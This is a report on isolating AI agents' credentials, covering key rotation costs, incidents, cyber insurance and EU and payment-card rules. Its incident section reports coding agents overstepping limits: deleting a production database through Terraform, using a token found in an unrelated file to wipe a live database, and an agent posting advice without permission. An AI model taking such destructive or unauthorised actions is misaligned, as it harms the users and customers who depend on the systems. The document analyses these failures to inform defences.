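Rotation is more useful against old leaks. If someone finds a key in a repository 60 days after it leaked, there is a two-in-three chance that a 90-day rotation schedule has already disabled it. Even yearly rotation would have disabled the four-year-old keys that GitGuardian found still working. Practitioners in the 2022 review recommend periodic rotation for secrets that can't expire on their own. A team that rotates its keys regularly also learns where they are before an emergency.

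The labour savings alone may not persuade a company to switch to short-lived credentials. If labour costs $100 an hour and moving an agent takes ten hours, the company spends $1,000 to save two hours of key rotation a year, and needs five years to recover the cost. A shared platform that cuts the move to two hours reduces this to one year. But a company that never rotates its keys saves no labour by switching, so companies with the oldest keys have the least to gain unless they also count the harm a stolen key could do.

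## Incidents involving shared or broad agent credentials

People at the affected companies published accounts of four incidents from 2025 and 2026 in which an AI product had enough access for one mistake or theft to do serious damage. Only one account gives saving money as the reason for the access, and the saving was $5 to $10 a month.

| Incident | Access involved | Reason given for its breadth | Time to recover |
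|---|---|---|---|
| DataTalks.Club, February 2026 | Control of cloud infrastructure that two projects shared | Saving $5–10 a month | 24 hours |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | A token for a whole hosting account | Unclear token settings | More than 30 hours |
| Salesloft Drift, August 2025 | Stored tokens for hundreds of companies' systems | None | 10 days at Cloudflare, from first warning to notifying customers |
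| Vercel, April 2026 | "Allow All" permissions on an employee's work account | None | About six months to close the case |

### DataTalks.Club: two projects in one setup

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which offers online courses in data engineering. In February 2026, he was using Claude Code to move a second project's website to Amazon's cloud. The agent used Terraform, a program that creates and deletes servers, databases and networks. Terraform lists everything it manages in a state file.

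In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, a post on his blog alexeyondata, Grigorev writes that he added the new site to the Terraform setup that already ran his course platform. Claude advised him to keep the two separate, but he combined them because sharing a private network would save a few dollars a month.

Grigorev had also changed laptops and left Terraform's state file, its record of the existing infrastructure, on the old one. Terraform therefore began to build everything again. Grigorev stopped it and told the agent to remove the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied over the old state file, and the agent unpacked it into the working folder without his noticing. The agent then suggested having Terraform delete everything listed in the state file, and Grigorev let it go ahead. The file now described the live course platform, so Terraform deleted the platform's database,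 network and servers. Amazon's system deleted the automatic backups along with the database.

Amazon's support staff found a copy of the deleted data that customers can't see, and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. To get a quick reply, Grigorev had bought a support plan that added about 10% to his cloud bill. If that bill is over $100 a month, the plan costs more than the shared network saved. His students lost the platform for a day, and many would have lost their coursework permanently without the hidden copy.

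If the new site had used its own Terraform setup, the course platform would not have been on the list. A separate cloud account would have been safer still if the agent had no credentials for the live one, because even the wrong list would have done no harm. Sharing saved at most $120 a year. If the chance of such an accident was 1% a year, sharing was worthwhile only if the accident would cost Grigorev and his students less than $12,000 in total.

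In a later interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Grigorev says he had turned off the agent's permission prompts and doesn't blame it for the deletion. He has since separated the two projects and now keeps backups that Terraform cannot delete. He still uses a single cloud account because he works alone and doesn't want the extra work of running two, but he says he would use separate accounts if he had a team. A single account may well be efficient for someone working alone, but a large company has more to lose and can spread the cost of a second account over many projects.

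### PocketOS: a token in an unrelated file

Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted PocketOS's live database on April 24, 2026, according to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*. PocketOS sells software that car rental firms use to manage bookings and payments.

*An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by PocketOS founder Jer Crane, describes an agent doing a routine task in staging, a test copy of the system. The agent encountered a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It looked for a token that would allow this and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS. But the token worked for everything in the Railway account, and a single request deleted the live database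 and made its backups unavailable.

When Crane asked the agent why it had done this, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's explanation after the fact is weak evidence of why it acted. The incident is stronger evidence that written rules were not enough, because Crane had given the agent safety rules and was using one of the most capable models then on sale.

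Crane writes that Railway's tokens cannot be limited and that "every token is effectively root", meaning it has full control. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab replies in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that customers can limit a token to one workspace, one project or one environment within a project. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway did not make this choice obvious, so the easiest way to create a token gave it more power than PocketOS needed.

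However, a narrower token might not have saved the database. The limits Abdelwahab describes for these tokens restrict where a token works, not what it can do there. If Crane needed to manage the live system's domains, even a token limited to that environment might have been able to delete the data there.

The agent was working on a staging system but could read a file containing a token for the live one, which is the "ambient authority" that Goel describes. Giving the agent its own identity would not have been enough, because it could still have used the token it found. A separate runtime with only the staging files would have been more reliable because it would have hidden the token.

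Railway could also have limited the damage without isolation. Customers who deleted a volume through its website had 48 hours to cancel, but deletions through its API took effect immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to the API.

More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data, and PocketOS was running on a three-month-old backup. Customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent a day helping the firms reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. The firms bore much of the immediate disruption, though they had no say in how PocketOS stored its tokens. Railway later recovered the database, and Abdelwahab writes that PocketOS has all its data back.

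Neither Crane nor Abdelwahab mentions licence fees or a deadline. Crane says PocketOS did not know what the token could do and would never have stored it otherwise. Crane's account suggests that PocketOS underestimated the risk rather than knowingly accepting it. Both accounts come from interested parties, though. Crane had contacted lawyers, and Railway was promoting its own tools for agents as the safer route.

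### Salesloft Drift: hundreds of companies' tokens in one place

Drift is an AI chatbot that companies put on their websites. Cloudflare, an internet security and hosting company, used it to let visitors get in touch and connected it to the Salesforce system that holds its support tickets. Such connections rely on OAuth tokens. Salesloft, the company behind Drift, stored these tokens for its customers.

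The security firm Mandiant found that an attacker got into Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025, then reached Drift's cloud environment and stole the tokens, SecurityWeek reports. The attacker used the tokens to copy data from many companies' Salesforce systems between August 8 and at least August 18, according to Krebs on Security (2025). The tokens worked without the chatbot, so the attacker didn't need to trick it with planted instructions.

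Cloudflare (2025) reported that the attacker first logged in to its system on August 12 and spent several days studying how the company handled support. On August 17, the attacker copied the text of its support tickets in just over three minutes. Some customers had pasted keys into their tickets, and Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens among those keys. It replaced all the tokens and found no suspicious activity associated with them.

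Cloudflare describes disabling "the Drift user account", so it seems to have given Drift a separate identity. The cost of an extra Salesforce licence led some companies to connect tools through an administrator's account, but it probably doesn't explain this breach. The weakness was in Drift's permissions, which let the attacker list every type of record in the system, count its users and read old tickets. A chatbot that only opens new tickets would not need to read old ones, but Drift may have had other functions that required this access.

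Cloudflare now advises companies to give outside tools the least access they need and to limit which IP addresses those tools can connect from. It does not explain why it gave Drift the access it did, so attributing that decision to cost or haste would be a guess.

Cloudflare also began rotating the secrets for its outside services every week. The attacker waited about four and a half days between the first login and the main theft. A weekly schedule would have had about a 65% chance of replacing the credential in that time, compared with 5% for a 90-day schedule. Replacing it would have helped only if the attacker could not also steal the new credential from Drift.

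Salesloft cut Drift's connections to Salesforce on August 20 and asked customers to reconnect, but its notice did not mention the token theft, according to Krebs on Security. Cloudflare learned on August 23 that the breach had affected it. On August 28, Google's investigators extended the warning to every token stored in or connected to Drift (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*). Separate tokens had not protected customers from a common theft, because Salesloft kept the tokens together.

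The breach also left users without the product. In early September, Mitchell (2025) reported in *The SalesLoft Drift Chatbot Is Set to Go Offline* that Salesloft would temporarily shut Drift down.

Cloudflare had to investigate the theft, disconnect every outside service from its Salesforce system and reconnect them one at a time. At the rates in the earlier rotation example, Cloudflare would need about 17 hours to create and revoke 104 tokens, and its customers would need about 35 hours to install and test them.

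People whose personal information leaked may recover some of their losses in court. In October, Caulder (2025) reported on a proposed class action against the two software companies in *Salesloft, AppFolio Face Class Action Over Data Breach*.

### Vercel: one employee's "Allow All"

Vercel hosts websites and applications for other companies. In April 2026 it disclosed that an attacker had entered its internal systems through an AI tool that an employee used. Context AI, which makes the tool, describes it in its *Security Update* (2026) as a workspace where agents help write documents and presentations and can act in a user's other applications. The employee had signed up with a work account and granted the tool "Allow All" permissions.

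An attacker broke into Context AI's cloud environment and probably took its users' OAuth tokens. Vercel (2026) explains that the attacker then took over a Vercel employee's Google work account, used it to enter the employee's Vercel account, and moved from there into Vercel's internal systems. The attacker obtained environment variables that customers had not marked as "sensitive", a setting that protects a variable from being read later. Many customers keep keys to other services in their environment variables.

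The agent had delegated access, which is only as narrow as the permissions the user grants. A token that could only edit the employee's presentations would probably not have let anyone take over the account. Vercel could also have prevented employees from granting outside tools such broad access. If its customers had used short-lived credentials instead of static keys, the stolen variables would have been much less useful to the attacker.

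Vercel traces the incident to the break-in at Context AI, while Context AI stresses that Vercel was not its customer and that Vercel's own settings appear to have allowed the grant. These accounts are compatible. Context AI had discovered the break-in a month earlier and told one customer. It learned that the attacker had probably also taken tokens only after Vercel gave it more information.

Vercel reported that the attack affected a limited number of customers. Those customers had to replace their exposed keys, and Vercel warned that deleting a project or account would not make the keys safe. Vercel closed the incident on October 16, 180 days after its first update. Context AI shut down the product.

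Neither company explains why the employee chose "Allow All". Haste is a natural guess, since users of coding agents approve nearly every request they see, but the employee may have thought the tool needed the access. Licence fees are an unlikely reason, because the employee was choosing permissions, not how many accounts to buy.

### Disputed and weaker cases

Amazon disputes a Financial Times report that its coding agent, Kiro, caused an outage in its cloud business in December 2025. According to Reuters' summary of the report, engineers had let Kiro make changes, and it decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The outage reportedly interrupted a customer-facing system for 13 hours.

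Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and not AI. It described a brief interruption to one cost-tracking service in one of its 39 regions, and said no customers had contacted it about the problem. The Financial Times also reported a second outage, which Amazon denies. According to Gizmodo's summary of the report, the second event did not affect any customer-facing cloud service, so Amazon and the newspaper may partly disagree about what counts as an outage.

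Amazon's version of events is, if anything, the stronger argument for narrow permissions. Neither an engineer nor an agent could have deleted the environment if the role had not allowed it. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, but has not explained why the role was too broad. Gizmodo reports that Amazon had pushed employees to use Kiro instead of rival tools. That pressure could have led people to hurry, but it is not evidence that anyone skipped a permission check to meet a deadline.

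The March 2026 incident at Meta had less to do with credentials. According to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*, an employee asked an agent to analyse a colleague's question on an internal forum, and the agent posted a reply without permission. Someone followed its flawed advice, which exposed sensitive data to unauthorised engineers for more than two hours. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating. Requiring approval before the agent could post might have helped, but a separate credential would not have stopped a person from acting on bad advice.

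### Why case reports give no incident rate

These cases show how broad access can turn a mistake or theft into a larger loss, but they can't be used to estimate how often that happens, because companies rarely publicize failures they can keep private. Cloudflare and Vercel had to tell customers to replace their keys, Crane wanted to pressure a vendor, and Grigorev writes a newsletter about his work. A company that restored an internal report from a backup after its agent deleted it would have no such reason to publicize the incident.

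Larger collections have the same problem. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the data security company Cyera, covers 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. That definition would exclude thefts like those at Salesloft and Vercel. If only a tenth of the roughly 85,000 American and British businesses with at least 250 employees had one incident each, there would be 8,500 cases, 45 times Cyera's total. Even the lowest survey rate was 47%, so either most incidents never become public or the surveys count many minor ones.

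Published incident reports also omit shared credentials that never caused a loss. If seven in ten published incidents involved a shared credential, and seven in ten agents also shared credentials, the incidents would not be evidence that sharing was riskier. To compare the risks, a researcher would need to count the agents with shared and with separate credentials, then record the incidents in each group over the same period.

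Published explanations also probably understate the role of cost. Grigorev could admit to saving $10 a month because he answered mostly to himself. A company facing a lawsuit has good reason not to write that it declined to pay for a separate account, or that a manager set a tight deadline. Its silence about money and deadlines is only weak evidence that they played no part.

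## Whether insurance can reward isolation

An insurer that sells a company cyber insurance shares the cost of an incident, so it has its own reason to want the company's agents isolated. It can ask about controls before selling a policy and offer better terms to companies that have them. In late 2026, several insurers expressly covered losses from AI agents, but there was little public evidence that any of them charged less when agents had separate identities. Even if they did, a 10% discount might cover only a quarter of the cost of isolation.

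An insurer usually starts with an application form. The answers help it set the premium (the yearly price), the deductible (the part of each loss the customer pays), the limit (the most the insurer will pay) and the exclusions (losses it won't cover). If the example firm reported that ten of its agents used the same key, an insurer could raise the premium or the deductible, lower the limit for losses involving agents, or exclude those losses.

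### What insurers covered in late 2026

The best-known AI exclusions apply to general liability policies, which mainly cover injury to other people and damage to their property. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, writes standard forms for American insurers. According to the law firm Fenwick, ISO introduced optional wording in January 2026 that removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal or advertising injury arising from generative AI. A lawyer quoted in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) sees more insurers asking state regulators for permission to use it. But Hinton's *RAND Read The Filings* (2026) reports that the research organisation RAND has no data on how many have adopted it.

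These exclusions have little bearing on isolation, because stolen records and deleted databases usually fall under a cyber policy. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) reports that cyber insurers are mostly clarifying how their existing wording applies to AI instead of excluding it. Beinsure's *Beazley confirms AI-affirmative cyber insurance coverage* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Beazley confirmed its cyber cover still applies when AI contributes to an insured incident.

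Erin Kenneally, whose company DLTASKOP aims to supply insurers with evidence for pricing AI risk, is more pessimistic. She says in an interview for *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) that insurers are removing AI coverage from policies faster than they are adding it. Both accounts could be right if the exclusions are spreading mainly outside cyber insurance. W. R. Berkley, for example, filed an exclusion for specialty policies that covers nearly every use of AI. RAND found that the largest group of insurers had taken no position, which leaves customers to argue about old policy wording after a loss.

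Cyber policies can also leave losses from overprivileged agents uncovered. Most pay only after a security event such as unauthorised access, but Claims Journal notes that an agent can cause a loss using access the company deliberately gave it. Grigorev's coding agent, for example, deleted his course platform by running a command he had allowed, using access he had given it. An insurer could reasonably deny that this was a security event.

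Some newer policies cover such cases. In November 2026, Cowbell, which insures small and mid-sized businesses, launched one for American companies whose agents act on their behalf. *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms* (Bacudo, 2026) lists its triggers, which include an agent exceeding its authorised scope, acting without a required approval or exposing data without authorisation. The policy is "non-admitted", which generally means that state regulators do not approve its wording and rates in advance. Cowbell (2026) also offers companies with revenues of $250 million to $1 billion a cyber policy that expressly covers AI incidents, with limits of up to $10 million.

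Insurance that covers an agent exceeding its scope can help companies with weak isolation more than others. If the example firm's systems fully enforced the support agent's scope, the agent could not exceed it. This coverage therefore matters most when an agent's permissions are broader than its instructions. Unless the insurer charges more for broad permissions, companies that keep permissions narrow help pay for the losses of companies that don't.

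### Whether insurers ask about agent identities

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. One threat is the "lethal trifecta", the programmer Simon Willison's term for an agent that can read private data, receive text from strangers and send messages out. The example firm's support agent can do all three.

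None of the 26 products expressly covered or excluded this risk, and the researchers concluded that public products "do not appear to price configuration risk directly". They recommend that insurers examine an agent's architecture, permissions and monitoring when deciding whether to accept a customer and on what conditions.

The study used product pages, regulatory filings and press reports, but insurers' application forms and private follow-up questions may be more specific, so some insurers could already be asking about shared credentials or sandboxes. At least one large insurer, AXA XL, considers the subject relevant. *One AI Failure, Four Policies* (Hinton, 2026) reports that Rebiah Bardot-Girard, its head of cyber risk consulting, said AI amplifies weaknesses in areas that include identity management. Insurers also ask detailed questions about AI in another field. Leung and colleagues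 report that insurers covering discrimination claims by employees want to see documented controls against bias.

The clearest link between insurance and agents' permissions is AIUC-1, a standard for companies that sell AI agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) wrote the standard and sells insurance tied to it. The start-up announced $15 million in funding in July 2025, according to Fortune (2025). In the version of AIUC-1 that LatticeFlow publishes, one control limits an agent's access and actions to those that fit its context and declared objectives. Others cover users' access and the environment where the model runs. A vendor could satisfy these controls and still let several agents share one key with narrow permissions.

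The example firm could use the certificate when it buys an agent whose isolation it cannot inspect, but it would provide much less information about the 50 agents the firm has set up itself.

### What a discount would pay for

Suppose the example firm pays $100,000 a year for cyber insurance, and isolating its agents would cost $40,000 a year, close to the extra licence fees for separate identities at Vault's list price. A 10% discount on the insurance would save $10,000, a quarter of the cost of isolation. Covering the full cost would take a 40% discount. These figures and the ones that follow are illustrative.

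Other terms could have a larger effect. Suppose an attacker has a 4% chance each year of hijacking one of the agents. The firm loses $1.5 million if the agents share credentials, but only $300,000 if they are isolated, because the attacker reaches fewer systems. Isolation therefore reduces the expected annual loss from $60,000 to $12,000, which saves $48,000 and costs $40,000.

Without insurance, the firm would isolate its agents and save a net $8,000. With a policy that pays everything above a $100,000 deductible, the firm pays $100,000 after an incident whether or not it has isolated them. The insurer gets the whole $48,000 benefit, so the firm has no financial reason to spend the $40,000 on isolation. Economists call this moral hazard, meaning that insurance makes a customer less careful because someone else pays for the loss.

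The insurer can restore the incentive by making its terms depend on isolation.

| Terms of the policy | Firm's expected yearly saving from isolation | Saving minus the $40,000 cost |
|---|---|---|
| Same premium and $100,000 deductible for all | $0 | −$40,000 |
| 10% discount for isolation | $10,000 | −$30,000 |
| $1 million deductible if agents share credentials, $100,000 if not | $36,000 | −$4,000 |
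| The same two deductibles and a 10% discount | $46,000 | $6,000 |
| No payment for the hijacking if agents share credentials | $56,000 | $16,000 |

In the last row, a firm with shared credentials bears the full expected loss of $60,000, while an isolated firm expects to pay $4,000 in deductibles. The condition is enough to change the decision without a discount.

Raising the deductible for every firm is a less targeted way to reward isolation. With a $200,000 deductible, the firm would pay the same amount with or without isolation, because even the smaller loss of $300,000 exceeds the deductible. With a $1 million deductible, isolation would save the firm $28,000 a year, but an isolated firm would have to pay the whole $300,000 loss itself.

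An insurer that trusted these numbers could offer the full 40% discount, because it would give up $40,000 in premium and save $48,000 in expected claims. An insurer that offered only 10% might doubt that isolation reduces losses that much, or that the firm had isolated its agents.

The table counts only average losses. Many firms would pay more than the average to avoid an uninsured loss of $1.5 million, and some need insurance to win contracts. CSIS, a Washington research organisation, argues in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* that many American businesses effectively cannot do what they cannot insure. For those businesses, a condition of cover would matter far more than the $56,000 suggests. CSIS also argues that insurers are influencing AI by withdrawing cover instead of setting standards for AI, though some, including Beazley and Cowbell,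 have moved the other way with their policies.

Even an exclusion can encourage isolation, because a firm without cover bears its whole loss. But the firm has to know about the exclusion, and Kenneally says most companies that have lost AI cover do not know it.

An insurer pays for the firm's own losses and for what the firm legally owes to others. If customers suffer harm for which they cannot recover compensation from the firm, preventing that harm saves the insurer nothing, and better pricing cannot change this. How far insurance can protect customers therefore depends on liability law.

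### What happened with multi-factor authentication

Insurers have tried to change companies' security before. After ransomware claims rose around 2020, many began to insist on multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login, such as a code from a phone), often as a condition of cover. This kind of term has the largest effect in the example above.

More companies adopted multi-factor authentication, but it is hard to say how much insurers' requirements contributed. Companies were also reading about ransomware attacks, and software vendors were making it easier to use. A convincing study would compare similar companies whose insurers introduced the requirement at different times.

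In *Does Insurance Have a Future in Governing Cybersecurity?*, Woods and Moore (2020) treat insurance as a form of governance, in which insurers assess a company's security, prescribe controls and help after an incident. They also identify market forces that limit how well this works. Competition is one, since an insurer that demands an expensive control can lose the customer to a rival that doesn't. The example firm might well accept a slightly higher premium from a rival to avoid $40,000 of work.

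Claims data suggest that how a company uses a security control matters as much as whether it has one. In *Using Data to Prioritize Cybersecurity Investments* (2023), the insurance broker Marsh McLennan compared companies' answers to security questionnaires with their later claims. Multi-factor authentication was associated with fewer successful attacks only where companies used it for all remote access, administrator accounts and sensitive data. Those companies were only about 1.4 times less likely to suffer a successful attack, and multi-factor authentication may not have caused the whole difference, because the companies may also have differed in other ways.

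Asking whether agents have separate identities could mislead an insurer in the same way, because agents with their own identities can still fetch the same password from a secrets manager. The insurer would learn more by asking how many agents can use each credential, which systems it opens, and whether the agents' runtimes contain any other keys.

### Checking the answers

A company can also give its insurer a wrong answer. In 2022 the insurer Travelers asked an American court to cancel a policy it had sold to International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer. Travelers said the company had claimed to use multi-factor authentication for administrator access but had used it only to protect its firewall. The two sides agreed to cancel the policy.

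Cancelling policies can deter false answers on insurance forms, but many companies do not know the correct answers, since nearly half the respondents in EMA's survey lacked a reliable inventory of their agents. A firm without one could sign a form in good faith and learn after an incident that it had no cover. The insurer would avoid paying the claim, but its condition for cover would not have led the firm to isolate anything.

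The firm may also change its deployment after it signs the policy. The example firm might start the year with 50 isolated agents and in the spring add 20 that share a key. If the insurer asks again only at renewal, it could cover those 20 agents for months based on an outdated answer.

Insurers can check some of a company's security from outside. In October 2026, Cowbell launched a tool that ranks improvements for each customer using its data on them, including security findings and signs of stolen data on criminal websites (Hinton, 2026, *Cowbell Wants The Cyber Policy Out Of The Drawer*). Scans for this kind of data could find a leaked key or one of the thousands of MCP servers that Zhou and colleagues found open to anyone, but they cannot show how many agents share a password inside a company. The launch shows that insurers are using such data, but not that customers who receive the advice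 have fewer losses.

Insurers would learn more by monitoring agents from inside customers' systems. Harbor, a San Francisco start-up that raised $10 million in October 2026, plans to watch every agent a customer runs, block harmful actions and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). In principle, it could notice a shared key within minutes and raise the customer's premium or require a change. But Harbor would need good isolation of its own, because a company that can control many customers' agents would be an attractive target for attackers, as Salesloft was when it stored hundreds of customers' tokens.

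With certification, one audit of a product can serve many buyers and insurers. The AIUC-1 standard has more than 50 controls, and AIUC repeats its technical tests every quarter between yearly audits, which helps detect changes to controls after signing. Outside firms such as BSI audit a vendor's policies and operations.

Zeltser, however, points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the vendor decides which agent to certify and what counts as an agent. The vendor also chooses its auditor, and auditors want repeat business. AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Zeltser compares this with credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which took payment from the companies they rated and inflated their ratings.

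AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money if certified agents caused losses. This incentive distinguishes AIUC from a rating agency, but its strength depends on how much of each loss AIUC bears itself rather than passing to other insurers. The best evidence would be a comparison of claims from certified agents with claims from similar uncertified agents.

### Pricing isolation with few claims

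To set a fair discount, an insurer must know how much isolation reduces losses. Records of AI incidents and lawsuits provide little evidence of this. In the incident database that RAND examined, 599 of 713 public generative AI incidents (84%) involved misinformation or deepfakes. Of 249 generative AI lawsuits, 150 concerned intellectual property or the way developers trained their models. Isolating a company's agents would have prevented few of these incidents or lawsuits.

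The same problem makes one of Kenneally's figures hard to interpret. She says that standard cyber controls did not help in 92% of AI incidents. If her incidents resemble RAND's, most did not involve a company's credentials or permissions, so the figure would not show that access controls fail to protect agents. Kenneally's company also stands to gain if insurers conclude that their usual questions are inadequate.

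Insurers can start rewarding isolation before they have a long history of claims. Early cyber insurers relied partly on scenarios, and insurers could do the same here by estimating what an attacker could reach through each of a customer's credentials.

Insurers could then gather better evidence than the surveys by recording each customer's permissions when the customer applies and counting that customer's losses over the following year. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers like the example firm, and half of them share credentials. At a 4% yearly incident rate, it would see about 20 claims from each half. That might be enough to detect a fivefold difference in average loss, but a few unusually large claims could easily obscure a difference of a quarter. Ten such insurers that pooled their data would have about 400 claims a year, but they would all have to ask applicants the same questions,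 and each would give up information that could help it compete with the others.

Companies that expect losses may be the most eager to buy insurance. The Geneva Association, an insurance industry research group, found hints of this in a survey, where companies that used generative AI extensively or had already had a serious incident tended to show more interest in insurance. If an insurer charges everyone the same price, careful companies may find the policy too expensive and leave. The remaining companies will have higher average losses, which pushes the price up. Asking about isolation would help an insurer keep careful customers.

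### When one failure hits many customers

Insurance works best when customers have losses at different times. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms that share credentials, each with a 4% annual chance of losing $1.5 million. If the incidents are independent, the firms' combined losses average $60 million a year and fall between about $42 million and $78 million in roughly 95% of years.

Now suppose all the firms use the same language model, and the only danger is a flaw that lets attackers hijack every customer's agents at once. If attackers find such a flaw in one year out of 25, the average annual loss is still $60 million, but losses are $1.5 billion in that year and zero in the others. The insurer has to hold far more money in reserve, buy insurance of its own, or refuse to cover the risk.

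Reinsurers, which insure insurance companies, share this concern. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re warns that flaws in a widely used model could cause losses across industries and countries at once, Bolivar reports in *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*. Leung and colleagues found no public product that covers this kind of combined loss and argue that the whole market needs to respond, because no single policy can solve the problem. Some insurers are discussing exclusions for such events, according to Claims Journal.

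Isolation would reduce the damage at each firm, though it would not stop the model from failing. With the figures above, the bad year would cost $300 million instead of $1.5 billion. An insurer that worries about that year should therefore value isolation at more than the $48,000 it saves per customer on average, and could offer a larger discount or require isolation for coverage.

That benefit depends on the failure reaching firms through their agents. Isolation would not reduce the losses from a theft like the one at Salesloft, where the attacker took customers' tokens from the vendor. To estimate its exposure to such a theft, an insurer would have to ask its policyholders which vendors store their credentials and count how many name the same one.

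## Whether regulation and liability can require isolation

European law already requires banks, cloud providers and some other companies to apply least privilege, and the payment card industry requires it by contract. These rules were written for people and ordinary programs, so it is often unclear whether several AI agents may share an account. For most other companies, sharing accounts becomes a legal problem mainly after a breach.

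### Four ways to make sharing more expensive

A rule can require a specific control, impose a general duty to be secure, make companies disclose breaches, or make them pay for the harm. In the earlier insurance example, isolation costs $40,000 a year and reduces the loss from a hijacking from $1.5 million to $300,000. With a 4% chance of a hijacking each year, isolation reduces expected losses by $48,000 a year.

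Now suppose the firm has no insurance and bears half of each loss, while its customers bear the rest. Isolation then saves the firm $24,000, which is $16,000 less than it costs. A rule would have to make up that difference for isolation to pay for itself.

| Kind of rule | What the firm pays for | What would make isolation pay |
|---|---|---|
| Specific control | Sharing, even if nothing goes wrong | A $160,000 fine, with a 10% chance of inspection each year |
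| General duty | Sharing, if the regulator judges it inadequate | A $320,000 fine, with the same chance of inspection and a 50% chance that the regulator objects |
| Disclosure | Notices to customers and lost sales | Disclosure that costs $400,000 more after a breach with shared credentials |
| Liability | Harm to customers | Bearing about 83% of the whole loss instead of 50% |

Disclosure encourages companies to isolate agents only if disclosing a large breach costs them more than disclosing a small one, because isolation limits the damage from a hijacking without making one less likely. For the same reason, a fixed fine for every breach would not reward isolation.

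### The payment card standard

PCI DSS is a contractual security standard for companies that handle payment card data, not a law. Card networks impose it on banks, which impose it on the merchants whose payments they process. The PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI DSS v4.0 to v4.0.1 Summary of Changes* names 4.0.1 as the current version.

The PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI DSS v4.0.1 SAQ D for Merchants* (2024), a self-assessment questionnaire, has separate requirements for programs' accounts and for shared credentials. A program's account may hold only the privileges the program needs to operate, and the company must review these accounts at intervals it sets through its own risk analysis. The privilege limit and the reviews became mandatory after 31 March 2025.

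PCI DSS allows shared credentials only "when necessary on an exception basis". The company must document the business reason, get management's approval, limit how long the sharing lasts and be able to trace every action to an individual user. *Does PCI DSS Requirement 8.2.2 allow users to share authentication credentials?*, an answer on the PCI Security Standards Council's website, explains that the aim is to hold individuals accountable and contain misuse faster.

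An agent is not an individual, and the requirements for program accounts do not explicitly call for a separate account for each program. Schellman, a compliance assessment firm, treats service accounts as shared accounts by default, but its advice concerns people who log in to them. An assessor and a company could therefore reasonably disagree about whether five agents sharing one account need an approved exception.

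The standard also bans hard-coded passwords in scripts and configuration files, but only for program accounts that a person could log in to. That ban does not cover a static API key that only an agent can use, though keeping one in a readable file may break other requirements.

The PCI Security Standards Council's *AI Principles* recommends giving AI systems "their own credentials, which can be easily tracked and revoked", and tying those credentials to the system so that a thief can't reuse them. These recommendations are guidance, and the only mandatory item is that AI systems must meet whatever PCI requirements already apply.

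### European duties on companies that deploy agents

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial companies in the EU since January 2025. A technical standard under the act requires these companies to uniquely identify the "natural persons and systems" that access their information. Companies must grant access according to least privilege and limit shared user accounts "to the extent possible". They must review access rights at least once a year, or every six months for systems that support critical functions. They must also avoid combinations of access rights that could be used to get around controls, similar to the banned pairs of permissions that Noyan tested.

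NIS2, a cybersecurity directive, covers mainly medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, transport and health. It imposes a general duty to take measures proportionate to the risk. A more detailed regulation covers certain digital businesses, including cloud providers, data centres, managed service providers, online marketplaces and social networks (European Commission, *NIS2*, 2024).

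The European Union regulation requires these businesses to apply least privilege, keep a register of access rights and "set up unique identities for network and information systems and their users". They may let several people share an identity only if it is necessary, approved and documented. The regulation does not specify whether five agents on one server count as five systems or one.

Under NIS2, a company must warn the authorities within 24 hours of an incident that seriously disrupts its operations and report on it within 72 hours. Euronews' *Eight EU countries still missing cyber rules for critical sectors* gives the maximum fine as €10 million or 2% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. The directive takes effect through national laws, some of which are recent, and the Commission has already proposed changes. Reed Smith's *Proposed amendments to NIS2* gives early 2027 as the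 expected date for a final text.

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, applies to far more companies because it covers anyone who handles the personal data of people in the EU while doing business there. It requires security appropriate to the risk but does not mention service accounts. After a breach, a company generally has 72 hours to notify the regulator, and people harmed by a violation can claim compensation.

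The AI Act has limited relevance to a support agent because its most detailed duties apply to high-risk uses. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists employment, education and credit assessment among these uses. A company that deploys a high-risk system must follow the provider's instructions, assign people to oversee the system and keep its logs. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules*.

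### European duties on software and model providers

The Cyber Resilience Act places duties on manufacturers of software and hardware, not on their customers. Products must come with "a secure by default configuration" and protection from unauthorised access, according to the text on cyberresilienceact.eu, an independent guide. A manufacturer and a business customer may agree on different defaults for a tailor-made product.

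The European Union's annexes require makers to tell users about foreseeable misuse that could create significant security risks. They also classify identity management systems, password managers and container runtimes as "important" products, which generally face stricter checks before sale.

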